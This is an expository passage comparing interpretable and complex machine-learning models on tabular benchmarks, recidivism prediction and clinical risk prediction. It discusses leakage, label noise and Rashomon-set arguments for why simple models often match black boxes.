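Two methods with equal ratings each have an expected win rate of 50%, and a lead of 400 points raises it to 91%. A random forest with default settings always has a rating of 1000. The next table lists some ratings from June 2025, when TabArena opened, and from October 2026, as Cheng and colleagues reproduce them. The three foundation models ran with default settings, and the other entries were tuned and ensembled.

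| Entry | Kind | June 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | foundation model | – | 1957 |
| LimiX-2 | foundation model | – | 1948 |
| TabPFN-3.5 | foundation model | – | 1859 |
| RealMLP | ordinary neural network | 1569 | 1476 |
| LightGBM | boosted trees | 1532 | 1411 |
| EBM | additive curves | 1292 | 1254 |
| Linear or logistic regression | weighted sum | 919 | 988 |

In June 2025, LightGBM led the EBM by 240 points, so it had about an 80% chance of winning a match between them (1/(1 + 10^(−240/400))). In October 2026, Kumo-Tabular led LightGBM by 546 points, so by the same formula it had about a 96% chance of winning.

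The evidence that ordinary neural networks beat boosted trees is much weaker. In June 2025, RealMLP led LightGBM by 37 points, which meant a 55% chance of beating it, and that lead came from mixing. Among tuned entries without mixing, CatBoost, another boosted-tree program, led with 1475 points to RealMLP's 1349. Mixing also raised the tuned EBM's score from 1236 to 1292, but a weighted mix of EBMs is harder to read than a single one.

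The readable models are closer to the boosted trees at predicting categories than the overall ratings suggest. Thirteen of the 51 datasets involve predicting a number instead, such as a house price, and a plain weighted sum does terribly on them. On the other 38, the October 2026 ratings were 1416 for LightGBM, 1302 for the EBM and 1070 for logistic regression. At those ratings, the EBM would win about one match in three against LightGBM and about one in 36 against Kumo-Tabular, which was rated 1920.

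LightGBM's rating fell 121 points between the two dates on the same 51 datasets, and nothing suggests that the program got worse. TabArena fits all the ratings together, and the number of entries had grown from 44 to 99. A rating can therefore be compared only with other ratings from the same board on the same date. Other boards also set their scales differently. BeyondArena sets XGBoost with default settings at 1000, and Neuralk-AI's private board sets the average of 12 outside models at 1000, so a 1200 on one of these boards may be better or worse than a 1200 on TabArena.

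The order at the top changes quickly. By 16 November 2026, TabArena had 109 entries, and a newer version of LimiX-2 had overtaken Kumo-Tabular. The leading models' error bars overlap, so a lead of 10 or 20 points among them means little. Their lead over the boosted trees is much larger than the error bars. In October, Kumo-Tabular's error bar ran from about 1858 to 2118, and LightGBM's from 1384 to 1437.

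Erickson and colleagues disclose that several of TabArena's founders develop models that compete on it, including TabPFN and RealMLP. They also publish the code and the results for each dataset, which helps outsiders catch unfair treatment of rival methods.

### More datasets and harder splits

For *OmniTabBench*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) collected 3,030 tabular datasets from three public repositories, using a language model to sort the candidates. On the 1,815 datasets small enough for TabPFN v2, they compared it with the best of three boosted-tree programs and the best of several ordinary neural networks. The results, published in April 2026, were close to a three-way tie. Boosted trees won on 31.6% of the datasets, ordinary neural networks on 33.9% and TabPFN v2 on 34.5%.

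Most of this apparent conflict with TabArena probably comes from the set-up. TabPFN v2 dates from early 2025 and is several versions behind the models that now lead. It was also the only model in its group, while each of the other two groups was represented by the best of several models and so had more chances to win. When Jiang and colleagues ranked every model separately, TabPFN v2 had the best average rank. They ran all the models with default settings, so the tie doesn't show how well the trees and the ordinary networks would have done with tuning.

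Before giving the data to any model, Jiang and colleagues clipped every numerical column, raising values below the 5th percentile to the 5th and lowering values above the 95th to the 95th. This may be harmless on average over 1,815 datasets, but it might matter for medicine, where the extreme readings are often the important ones. In a column of blood pressures, for example, clipping makes a patient in shock look the same as one whose pressure is merely low.

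The study's more useful finding is that rankings from small benchmarks are unreliable. Jiang and colleagues ranked the models on random subsets of their datasets. With fewer than 50 datasets, the rankings varied widely, and sometimes a boosted-tree program or an ordinary neural network came first by luck. Many older papers in which one model was named the winner used fewer than 50 datasets, some as few as 5 or 11. TabArena has 51, just above that threshold, though its experiments are each repeated on several splits and its datasets were chosen with more care.

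The best method also depended on the kind of table. Boosted trees tended to win on tables with lopsided columns, where a few values were far from the rest. Ordinary networks did best on larger tables with many categorical columns. The datasets that TabPFN v2 won had about 2,800 rows on average, compared with 6,100 for those won by boosted trees and 8,300 for those won by ordinary networks.

TabArena and OmniTabBench both split each table at random, so the test rows come from the same period and places as the training rows. But a hospital trains a model on last year's patients and uses it on next year's, or buys one built on another hospital's records. Adding more datasets cannot fix this limitation. Erickson and colleagues excluded 68 of the 119 datasets that met TabArena's other criteria because a random split was inappropriate for them, which left the 51 in the benchmark.

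In June, *Beyond IID* (2026) introduced BeyondArena, a benchmark of 142 datasets that includes such cases. Of these, 103 have random splits. The other 39 are split by time, so that the test rows come later than the training rows, or by group, so that, for example, all of one patient's visits are in either the training set or the test set. Twenty-seven of the datasets have more than 100,000 rows. The open foundation models available at the time did well with up to 100,000 training rows, but tuned traditional methods beat them on larger tables and on grouped data.

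Newer foundation models have since taken the lead on BeyondArena overall. Cheng and colleagues report that in October 2026 Kumo-Tabular had 1429 points, tuned and ensembled LightGBM had 1150, and linear models had 908. Kumo-Tabular's lead gives it an 83% chance of winning a match against LightGBM, compared with 96% on TabArena. The rating pools all 142 datasets, most of which have random splits, so a model can rank first without doing well on the others. In November, Seldon was second on the datasets with random splits and fourth on the full set. Neuralk-AI mainly reports results on the random splits because its models do not represent time or groups.

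Logistic regression also does better on BeyondArena, where its chance of beating LightGBM on classification datasets is about 25%, compared with 12% on TabArena. This may be partly because BeyondArena tries only 25 settings per method instead of 200, which could leave LightGBM short of its best performance. The two benchmarks also use different datasets. The figures are compatible with simple models holding up better when the data change, but it is too early to conclude that they do.

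### What a rating leaves out

An Elo match records who won and ignores by how much. A model that is better by a hair on every dataset would get a very high rating. For the size of the gain, TabArena reports a second figure, which it calls improvability:

(the model's error − the best entry's error) / the model's error.

On the 38 datasets that ask for a category, the October 2026 averages were 5.7% for Kumo-Tabular, 19.3% for LightGBM, 22.1% for the EBM and 32.1% for logistic regression. For yes-no questions the error is 1 minus the AUROC, so the percentages can be turned into something more familiar. Suppose the best entry on some task has an AUROC of 0.920, and the other models trail it by their average amounts:

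| Model | Improvability | AUROC in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | 5.7% | 0.915 |
| LightGBM | 19.3% | 0.901 |
| EBM | 22.1% | 0.897 |
| Logistic regression | 32.1% | 0.882 |

The difference between LightGBM and the EBM is 0.004, although LightGBM wins two matches out of three. The difference between Kumo-Tabular and the EBM is 0.018. Out of 1,000 pairs of one patient who deteriorates and one who stays well, Kumo-Tabular would put about 18 more in the right order than the EBM. Whether that is worth losing a readable model depends on the consequences of a wrong order, which leaderboards don't measure. The averages also hide large differences between datasets, and the "best entry" was picked from 99 after the results were known, so some of its lead is luck.

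The yes-no comparisons don't measure calibration, because AUROC measures only ranking. *TABRELIBENCH* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested 11 foundation models for reliability as well as accuracy, on 160 datasets where the model predicts a category and 81 where it predicts a number. It compared them with XGBoost, RealMLP and BART, an older statistical method that adds up many small trees and gives an uncertainty range with each prediction.

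All 11 foundation models had better average ranks than every comparison model on accuracy and on the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome. Ten of the 11 were also ahead on direct measures of calibration. Their higher accuracy therefore does not seem to come with badly calibrated risks, at least when the test rows resemble the training rows.

The best foundation model depended on the measure. LimiX-2 had the best average rank for accuracy, TabPFN-3.5 for the Brier score, and Causilo for how closely confidence matched accuracy. The rankings also differed from TabArena's. Zhao and colleagues suggest that developers may have fitted their models too closely to TabArena, though the different datasets and procedures could also explain the difference.

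A model's uncertainty estimates can be reliable on average but unreliable for part of the data. When a model predicts a number, it can give an interval that should contain the true value 90% of the time. The foundation models' intervals came close to 90% overall. Zhao and colleagues then found the slice of each dataset where the intervals failed most often and tested that slice on new rows. Every model did worse there than overall, though the drop was small for TabPFN-3.5 and Causilo. XGBoost's intervals fell well short of 90% in both tests, even though they were the widest. Zhao and colleagues also tried nine standard ways to correct the intervals afterwards, but none consistently closed the gap in the worst slice. In hospital data, such a slice might be very old patients or those with a rare combination of illnesses.

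Models of every kind tended to be less accurate and worse calibrated on datasets where similar rows often had different answers. Among foundation models, most of the variation in scores came from the choice of dataset and only a little from the choice of model.

Speed is a smaller obstacle than it used to be. Among the ten best entries on TabArena in November 2026, the median time to predict 1,000 rows ranged from under 0.1 seconds to over 8, on whatever hardware each developer used. A tuned EBM took about 0.02 seconds in the 2025 tests. Any of these is fast enough for a ward. Storage may be a bigger problem, because a foundation model needs the records of past patients, or something computed from them, for every prediction, while a finished printed scoring table needs none. Cheng and colleagues warn that mislabelled or outdated rows in those records can make a foundation model's predictions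 worse without any visible sign.

The largest gap in this evidence is that the benchmarks test few interpretable models. TabArena includes EBMs and linear models, BeyondArena includes linear models but no EBM, and OmniTabBench and TabReliBench include neither. None of the four includes an optimised rule list (such as those from CORELS), a scoring table (such as those from RiskSLIM), or a small tree trained to copy a foundation model's predictions. A hospital can learn from these benchmarks that Kumo-Tabular would probably rank its patients better than LightGBM does, but not how much accuracy it would lose by using a ten-row scoring table.

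## Do complex models predict better in medicine, criminal justice and other high-stakes work?

Medical researchers and criminologists have tested many of the readable models that the leaderboards leave out. On most of their data, a regression or an EBM comes within one or two hundredths of the best black box's AUROC. Some papers report larger gaps, but several of these closed when someone removed a faulty input or tried a better simple model. The gaps that have held up best come from models that use years of a patient's records.

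### Predicting rearrest

For a COMPAS assessment, defendants answer 137 questions after arrest, according to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, including whether their parents ever went to jail and how many of their friends take illegal drugs. The result is a score from 1 to 10. To measure accuracy, researchers usually treat a score of 5 or more as a prediction of rearrest within two years.

Much simpler methods predict as well as COMPAS on the Broward County records. Angelino and colleagues compared COMPAS with their short rule lists on defendants whose records had not been used to find the rules. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, fitted a regression to two facts, a defendant's age and number of previous convictions. They also recruited people online, showed them seven facts about each of 1,000 defendants and pooled their predictions.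 The pooled predictions were right 67% of the time, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the online experiment and fitted a regression to five facts.

| Method | Facts used | Correct predictions | COMPAS in the same comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
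| Short rule lists (CORELS) | age, sex, criminal record | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| Two-variable regression | age, previous convictions | about 67% | 65.4% |
| Online recruits, pooled | seven | 67% | 65.2% |
| Five-variable regression | age, sex, charge, adult and juvenile record | 68% | 65% |

About 48% of the 1,000 defendants reoffended, so predicting "no" for everyone would have been right 52% of the time. None of the methods does much better than that. The rule lists' half-point lead over COMPAS is not meaningful, because both scores varied by almost two points from one test set to the next. Both the rule lists and COMPAS also wrongly predict rearrest more often for black defendants than for white ones.

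equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* gives the objections of the company that sells COMPAS. Only six of the 137 answers go into the risk score, it argues, and the others describe what help a defendant needs. It also suspects that Dressel and Farid built and tested their two-variable model on the same data, which would flatter it. In fact they held back a fifth of the defendants for testing, though these came from the same county, so the company is right that the model had no outside test.

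If the score has six inputs, COMPAS is itself a small model. Rudin adds that experts designed it by hand rather than with a standard machine-learning algorithm. The Broward results are therefore a good argument against paying for a secret formula, but they provide no evidence about neural networks.

The number of inputs also affects how often clerks make mistakes. Rudin assumes that people mistype 1% of the entries on a form. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that a form with 130 entries has at least one is

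1 − 0.99^130 ≈ 73%.

The figure is about 6% with six entries and 3% with the three facts in the rule list. Many mistakes would not change the score, but Rudin reports that some have decided whether a defendant got bail. Outsiders can't check which figure applies to COMPAS.

Counting correct yes-no predictions can also hide real differences between models. Lin and colleagues tried to predict violent rearrest, which only 11% of the defendants experienced. COMPAS and a regression were both right 89% of the time, the same as a rule that always predicts "no". Ranking people by risk was more informative. In data from a southwestern state, Lin and colleagues gave a regression 15 facts about each person, including employment and drug use. The extra information helped this simple model outperform an established questionnaire, the LSI-R. The half of the group that the regression ranked as riskiest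 contained 80% of the people who later went back to prison, compared with 74% for the LSI-R.

*Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?* (Bansak, 2018) compared a regression with boosted trees, both using the seven facts from the Broward experiment. The trees were slightly better calibrated. Both models were much better calibrated than the pooled answers of the online recruits, who were overconfident as a group.

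*In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020) is the widest test of interpretable models against black boxes in this field. Its models predicted six kinds of new conviction, such as violent and drug offences, within six months and within two years. For the two-year predictions, the AUROCs of the best interpretable model and the best black box differed by 0.003 to 0.017 in Broward County and by 0.007 to 0.009 in Kentucky. The six-month differences were a little larger, up to 0.026 in Broward.

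Most of the interpretable models that came so close were sums of curves, such as EBMs, and the shortest tables did worse. One RiskSLIM table for Broward has three rows, each worth 1 point: an age of 31 or under, four or more earlier misdemeanour charges, and any charge in the last three years. The score starts at −2, so a person with no points has a 12% risk and a person with three points has a 73% risk. Dana, the 22-year-old from the rule-list example, gets 1 point for her age. A recent charge would add another and raise her risk to 50%. In Kentucky, RiskSLIM's tables did worse than the other interpretable models, and for one outcome they scored 0.003 below the Arnold Public Safety Assessment, a published seven-factor table that courts there already used.

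Moving a model to another state reduced its accuracy far more than choosing an interpretable one did. When Wang and colleagues trained standard models in Kentucky and tested them in Broward, the AUROC for any new conviction within two years fell by 0.035 to 0.060. It fell by 0.051 to 0.086 in the other direction, and interpretable models lost 0.046 to 0.120. The risk of a new conviction peaks in the early to mid 30s in Kentucky but before 30 in Broward, so a model fitted to the age pattern in one place misestimates risk in the other. An interpretable model makes this mismatch easier to notice but doesn't prevent it.

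### Reviews of clinical prediction

Medicine has hundreds of similar comparisons. For years, *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, 2019) was the standard reference. It covered papers from January 2016 to August 2017, and the reviewers rated each comparison's risk of bias from design flaws. In the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, machine learning ranked patients no better than logistic regression on average, though it did look better in those with a high risk.

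*COVID-19 Prognostic Models* suggests that this second result might reflect an advantage of machine learning over analysis by people. A more likely explanation is that the flaws favoured machine learning. When the test set is poorly separated from the training data, a flexible model's score can be inflated in more ways, and researchers who want to promote a new method may put less work into the regression.

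The review is now old, but newer ones have mostly had similar results. *Machine learning to predict adverse perinatal outcomes* (Zhang, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) covers 90 studies of preterm birth, small babies and stillbirth. Forty-eight papers gave AUROCs for both kinds of model. The median gain from machine learning was 0.01 for both preterm birth and small babies, and 0.02 for stillbirth. Only the stillbirth gain was statistically significant. A pooled estimate for preterm birth was higher, at 0.03, but the results behind it varied enormously.

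Even these small gains may be overestimates. Zhang and colleagues compared the best machine-learning model in each paper with the best regression, which favours whichever type was tried more often. They rated the evaluation in all 90 studies as having a high risk of bias, and found no improvement since 2022. Only 11 tested a model on outside data.

Reviews of other conditions give similar figures. For obesity, *Comparing logistic regression and machine learning for obesity risk prediction* reports average AUROCs of 0.75 for regression and 0.76 for machine learning. *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* covers models that predict which stroke patients will do badly even though doctors reopen the blocked artery. Regression models averaged 0.83, with a range of 0.78 to 0.87, while machine-learning models averaged 0.81, with a wider range of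 0.65 to 0.98.

Very high scores from small studies are often suspect. *Prediction models for progression and outcomes in degenerative cervical myelopathy* reviews models for a disease that compresses the spinal cord in the neck. One machine-learning model scored 0.93, while a three-variable regression scored 0.74 to 0.77. But researchers had tested the regression on patients from elsewhere, and none of the machine-learning models had passed such a test. One of the machine-learning models used 1,032 measurements from scans, about 12 for every patient who had the outcome. With so many measurements and so few cases, some measurements will match the outcome by chance.

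A large dataset doesn't guarantee a sound comparison either. HealthExec's *Machine learning models about as trustworthy as conventional means for risk prediction* describes a study of 3.6 million British patients that tested 19 methods of predicting a heart attack or stroke within ten years, 12 of them machine learning. The machine-learning methods' predictions for individual patients were no more consistent than those of the statistical methods. Models of both kinds did worst when they assumed that patients whose records had stopped had stayed healthy, since some of those patients may have moved away.

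### Two survey questions worth 0.05 AUROC

Some of the studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed predicted a birth outcome from the baby's weight or the method of delivery, neither of which is known in mid-pregnancy. Using an input that is a consequence of the outcome causes target leakage, which makes a model perform better in testing than it will in use. A study from September 2026 measured how much leakage can inflate test results, and whether complex models gain more from it than simple ones.

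In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) used 442,067 people's answers to a 2022 American health survey. The task was to identify the 5.7% who said they had ever had a heart attack. Dozens of earlier papers on this survey report AUROCs of about 0.89.

The full set of 39 inputs includes a past diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease and a past CT scan of the chest. Many people get that diagnosis or scan because of a heart attack. Bin Tareaf and colleagues trained ten models with these two inputs, then without them, and then on only 15 facts that people can report without a doctor's help, such as age, weight and smoking. They had fixed the sets of inputs before fitting any model. The AUROCs of five of the ten were:

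| Model | All 39 inputs | Without the two | 15 self-reported inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8911 | 0.8405 | 0.8192 |
| EBM | 0.8927 | 0.8430 | 0.8225 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 0.8933 | 0.8439 | 0.8224 |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.8927 | 0.8432 | 0.8218 |
| TabICL (foundation model) | 0.8933 | 0.8440 | 0.8222 |

The ten models scored between 0.8905 and 0.8933 with all the inputs, and between 0.8395 and 0.8440 without the two leaky inputs. Removing those inputs lowered every model's score by about 0.05, more than ten times the difference between the best and worst models. TabICL scored only 0.001 higher than the EBM.

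Bin Tareaf and colleagues decided in advance that the EBM would count as "non-inferior" if the data ruled out a shortfall of more than 0.005. The EBM met this standard against all nine comparison models on every set of inputs. It also took 0.1 seconds to score 88,413 people, while TabICL took 1,154 seconds on a graphics processor. That difference matters for repeated screening of a whole country, but much less in a clinic, since TabICL averaged about 13 milliseconds per person.

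At first, the foundation models were better calibrated. Their predicted risks were off by about 1 percentage point on average, compared with 23 to 29 points for the classical models. The classical models' larger errors came from a training option that gives rare cases extra weight and so inflates every predicted risk. Without that option, the EBM's error fell to 0.3 points.

All the models could still perform differently across groups. Bin Tareaf and colleagues set an alarm threshold meant to detect at least 85% of past heart attacks. At that threshold, the EBM detected 89.0% of those in men but only 75.4% of those in women. Over five repetitions, the gap between men and women averaged 12.8 percentage points for the EBM and 12.7 for XGBoost.

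Removing every term that uses sex from the EBM still left a gap of 4.3 points, because other inputs acted as proxies for sex. Weakening those terms and then adjusting the starting value separately for men and women reduced the gap to 1.0 point. But setting a separate threshold for each sex, which works with any model, did about as well, leaving 1.3 points for the EBM and 1.1 for XGBoost. Editing the EBM has the advantage that a reviewer can see and undo each change. Both repairs also widened the difference between the sexes in the share of alarms that are correct, from 3.8 points to 7.0.

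The EBM's own terms show exactly how much each input matters, so researchers could also use it to check the accuracy of post-hoc explanations. When LIME, a popular explanation method, was applied to the EBM, it put about 81% of pairs of inputs in the right order of importance, and only about six of its top ten inputs were in the true top ten. Another method, KernelSHAP, got about 94% of pairs right after 500 samples. Such errors can't be measured this way in a black box, because there is no true ranking to compare against.

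Finally, Bin Tareaf and colleagues froze the models and thresholds and applied them to 430,755 people from the 2023 survey. No model's AUROC fell by more than 0.0016. With the frozen thresholds, the models identified 85.5% to 86.2% of past heart attacks, which met the target.

This is strong evidence about the survey, but the task is odd because the models identify people who survived a heart attack and know about it, and a clinic could simply ask them. Predicting a first heart attack is harder and more useful. Some leakage probably remains, since a heart attack can change a person's general health or the date of their last check-up. The 2023 test covers a new year but uses the same country and questionnaire, so it is much less demanding than moving a model from Kentucky to Florida.

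TabICL and TabPFN v2 are also no longer the best foundation models. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow*, Cannistraci and Vogt (2026) tested eight such models on 171 datasets, eight of them clinical. A newer model, TabFM, beat tuned boosted trees, even after they replaced half of its processing blocks with a single linear step. Across the eight models, this replacement lowered the median AUROC by at most 0.002. So even where a large network predicts better, much of its size may be unnecessary, though the smaller version is still a black box.

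### Civil wars, aftershocks and weak baselines

Leakage can also make a complex model look more accurate than a simple one, if only the complex model benefits from it. Political scientists had long used logistic regression to predict civil wars, and several papers claimed that methods such as random forests were far better. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) re-examined four of these papers and found leakage in all of them. After they corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform meaningfully better than decades-old regressions.

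One of the errors is easy to make because records on poor and violent countries have many blanks, which researchers often fill with estimates. One paper did this for the training and test data together, so the estimates leaked information from one to the other. A flexible model can use leaked information more easily than a weighted sum can. Kapoor and Narayanan also surveyed other sciences and reported that leakage had affected 294 papers across 17 fields.

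A complex model can also look good because it is compared with a poor baseline. In 2018, DeVries and colleagues trained a neural network with 13,451 parameters to predict where aftershocks follow a large earthquake. Its AUROC was 0.85, against 0.58 for a standard formula based on the stress that the earthquake puts on nearby rock. A year later, Mignan and Broccardo matched the network with a logistic regression, which is equivalent to a single unit of a neural network, using only the distance from the fault and the fault's average slip.

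The same problem affects the most favourable recent review of machine learning in cardiology. *Comparing machine learning models and traditional approaches* (Guo, Bao and colleagues, 2026) pooled 12 studies on detecting narrowed heart arteries, with 89,143 patients. Machine learning's AUROC was 0.09 higher than that of the traditional methods, a large gap. But two of the 12 "machine learning" models were logistic regressions. The traditional methods were mostly established scores, such as the Framingham score, which was designed to predict long-term risk, and in one study they were human readers.

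Guo and colleagues also averaged each algorithm's results over all 41 studies in their review. The averages were 0.78 for logistic regression, 0.79 for deep learning and 0.82 for XGBoost. These averages come from different patients and inputs, so they are a rough guide at best. But they suggest that most of the 0.09 difference came from fitting a new model to local data, which a hospital can do with a regression.

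In the Korean validation, DeepCARS predicted cardiac arrest better than the older scoring tables, and a hospital choosing between DeepCARS and NEWS2 as they stand should count that in its favour. Here too, though, it is unclear how much of the lead is due to the neural network. To find out, researchers would have to train a regression or an EBM on the same readings from the same patients.

### Where complex models do better

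Machine learning sometimes scores higher than simpler methods. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of risk prediction models for anastomotic leak* covers leaks after stomach cancer surgery and includes only models that researchers had tested on patients outside the group used to build them. Machine learning models averaged 0.846 and regression models 0.775. The machine learning average comes from only two studies, and the difference could be due to chance.

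*Machine-learning-based prediction models for high-need high-cost patients* offers firmer evidence, from national insurance and health-check records. Logistic regression scored 0.824 at predicting which people would need unusually expensive care, compared with 0.842 for a neural network and 0.844 for boosted trees.

In the same study, when the models used only age, sex and health-care costs, the network still scored 0.839, the trees 0.841 and the regression 0.821. The gap barely changed, so it can't depend on subtle patterns among hundreds of medical facts. The regression probably fit the relation between past and future costs poorly, because a weighted sum counts every extra dollar the same. An EBM could fit that relation as a curve and might have closed most of the gap.

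Large language models can read a patient's whole record, including the doctors' notes. In 2025, Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on several clinical predictions. Both were less accurate and worse calibrated than conventional models trained on hospitals' own records. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are several generations old, so the result is weak evidence about current language models.

Networks trained directly on health records have done better. In 2018, Rajkomar and colleagues at Google used the complete electronic records of about 216,000 hospital stays at two American medical centres, including laboratory results, prescriptions and notes. A day after admission, their networks predicted death in hospital with AUROCs of 0.95 at one centre and 0.93 at the other. A traditional early-warning score reached 0.85 and 0.86.

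In a fairer comparison in that paper's supplement, a logistic regression given many more inputs from the same records reached 0.93 and 0.91. The networks' lead over it was therefore about 0.02, and most of the improvement over the warning score came from the extra data. That regression was too large to follow by hand. Rajkomar and colleagues also trained separate models for the two centres, so it is unclear how well either model would work at the other centre.

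The gap is larger when the order of events matters. In 2023, Placido and colleagues tried to predict pancreatic cancer, which is rare and usually found late, from the diagnoses of about six million Danes over many years. Their best model was a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, which used each person's diagnoses and their dates. It reached an AUC of 0.88 for predicting cancer within three years, compared with 0.81 for a simpler model that ignored the order of the diagnoses.

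Part of that accuracy came from symptoms of cancers that doctors were about to find. When Placido and colleagues left out records from the three months before each cancer diagnosis, the transformer's AUROC fell to 0.83. When they applied the Danish model to the records of American military veterans, its AUROC was only 0.71. A new model trained on the veterans' records reached 0.78. Moving the Danish model unchanged to the American records lowered its AUROC by more than twice the transformer's lead over the simpler model in Denmark.

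## Why would a simple model match a complex one?

Some of the factors that determine whether someone is arrested or falls ill are not in any record. No model can predict their effects, so a complex model has less room to outperform a simple one. This is the main explanation researchers offer for why the two perform almost equally well in courts and clinics. It fits rearrest well but some other tasks poorly, and the theorems behind it prove less than their popular summaries suggest.

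### How noise shrinks a lead

Take a yes-no outcome, and suppose that each recorded answer, or label, has a chance *e* of being the wrong way round. A model's accuracy against the correct answers is *a*. The model agrees with the recorded label if both are right, which has probability a(1 − e), or if both are wrong, which has probability (1 − a)e. Adding the two gives

observed accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + (1 − 2e)a.

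The noise multiplies every difference between two models by 1 − 2e:

| Noise (e) | A perfect model | A model that is right 95% of the time | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 95% | 5 points |
| 0.2 | 80% | 77% | 3 points |
| 0.4 | 60% | 59% | 1 point |

The smaller lead is also harder to detect. These two models disagree on 5% of cases at any noise level, so with 1,000 test cases the standard error of the measured lead stays at about 0.7 points. That is precise enough to detect a five-point lead, but the test could easily miss a one-point lead. Measuring the one-point lead with the same relative precision would take about 25 times as many cases.

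The smaller lead means different things depending on where the noise comes from. If the outcome is partly random, the better model's real advantage is only one point. But if clerks have entered the wrong diagnosis for 40% of patients, the weaker model still misjudges five more patients in every 100 than the better one, and the test shows a difference of only one. In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) cite estimates that 8% to 38.5% of the labels in real datasets are noisy, and suspect a mixture of causes.

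The best methods predict rearrest correctly about 68% of the time on the Broward County records. If that were the highest accuracy possible, *e* would be 0.32, and a five-point lead would shrink to 1.8 points. This estimate is rough because nobody knows the true ceiling and some people's futures are much easier to predict than others'.

### Two kinds of avoidable error

A model's error rate on new cases has three parts:

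error = noise + approximation error + estimation error.

Approximation error is what the model's class cannot express, such as a risk that rises and then falls when the class allows only straight lines. Estimation error is what the model failed to learn because it had too few examples. In this invented comparison, the noise is 20%, and the estimation error falls with the square root of the number of records, which is a common rule of thumb:

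| Model and data | Noise | Approximation | Estimation | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring table, 1,000 records | 20% | 3% | 1% | 24% |
| Neural network, 1,000 records | 20% | 0% | 5% | 25% |
| Scoring table, 100,000 records | 20% | 3% | 0.1% | 23.1% |
| Neural network, 100,000 records | 20% | 0% | 0.5% | 20.5% |

More data removes most of the network's estimation error but doesn't reduce the scoring table's approximation error. Cleaner labels also favour the network. Without noise, the scoring table's approximation error would grow from 3 points to 5, and the network would need fewer examples to find the pattern. But a pretrained tabular foundation model has already learned from millions of other data tables, so its estimation error on a small dataset can be far lower than the dataset's size suggests. This is probably why these models do well where ordinary networks struggled.

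The approximation error depends heavily on which models count as simple. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman wrote that accuracy generally requires complex methods. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, replies that Breiman was probably thinking only of linear models and greedily built trees. In a linear model, the predicted risk of rearrest has to rise or fall steadily with age, while in a sum of curves it can fall and then level off.

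Breiman had heard much the same from Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO). Hoadley found that his models performed equally well with anywhere from 27 to 36 inputs, and that his scorecard slightly beat a neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman called this an exception, but Rudin considers it the norm, and later results on credit data support her.

### Many good models

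Breiman also gave a name to the observation that very different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called it the Rashomon effect, after a 1950 film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a killing. The *Rashomon set* makes this precise. For a class of models F, a loss L (such as the error rate on the training data) and a margin θ,

Rashomon set = all models f in F with L(f) ≤ L(best model in F) + θ.

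The *Rashomon ratio* is the size of this set divided by the size of F. If a class contains 1,000 scoring tables and 30 of them are within one percentage point of the best, the ratio at θ = 0.01 is 3%.

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compares seven kinds of model on a FICO dataset of loan defaults. Their accuracy ranged from 69.7% to 73.8%, and the best was an interpretable two-layer additive model. Boosted trees, an eight-layer neural network and a decision tree with seven leaves all reached about 72%. An algorithm found the decision tree in about eight seconds. The models relied on different variables. Scrambling an outside estimate of each borrower's risk raised the boosted trees' loss by 18% but the additive model's by only 1%.

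If many models are good, some of them may be simple. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, turn this intuition into a theorem, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Take a complex class, such as regressions with any weights, and a simple class inside it, such as scoring tables with a few whole-number points.
2. Assume that every good complex model has a simple model within a distance δ, where distance measures how much two models' outputs differ.
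3. Assume that the loss is smooth, so that two models within δ of each other differ in loss by at most Kδ, for some constant K.
4. Pick as many good complex models as possible while keeping every pair more than 2δ apart. Call their number B. A larger Rashomon set generally has room for more of them.
5. Each of the B models has a simple neighbour, and they are too far apart to share one. There are therefore at least B different simple models, each at most Kδ worse than a good complex one.
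6. A small class leaves little room for overfitting, so these simple models will probably do about as well on new cases as on the training data.

The argument depends mostly on step 2. If that step holds, a single good complex model is enough to guarantee that one simple model is nearly as good. A large Rashomon set only increases the number of such simple models.

Size matters more in another version, which treats the simple class as a random draw from the complex one. If 1% of 100,000 complex models are good, a simple class of 526 randomly drawn models is enough for the guarantee to hold with 99% probability. If only 0.1% are good, the class needs 5,156 models. Semenova, Rudin and Parr acknowledge that nobody would choose a simple class this way.

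Their own measurements show that this version is far from practice. They estimated Rashomon ratios for decision trees of depth seven on 38 datasets, with a margin of five points. The ratios they call large were around 10⁻³⁷%, or one tree in 10³⁹. They are this small partly because a full tree of this depth has 128 leaves, and there are about 3 × 10³⁸ ways to label them yes or no. A random draw would need more than 10³⁹ simple models to have a good chance of including an accurate one. Real classes of simple models must therefore be much more likely than a random sample to contain an accurate model, which is again the assumption in step 2.

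In experiments by Semenova, Rudin and Parr, five standard algorithms, from logistic regression to boosted trees, had training results within about five points of one another whenever the ratio was large. When the ratio was small, the algorithms sometimes agreed and sometimes did not. A builder can therefore run several standard methods, which takes little effort, and treat similar scores as a reason to search for a simple model. Five points is a wide range, though, because most of the disputed gaps are only one or two points.

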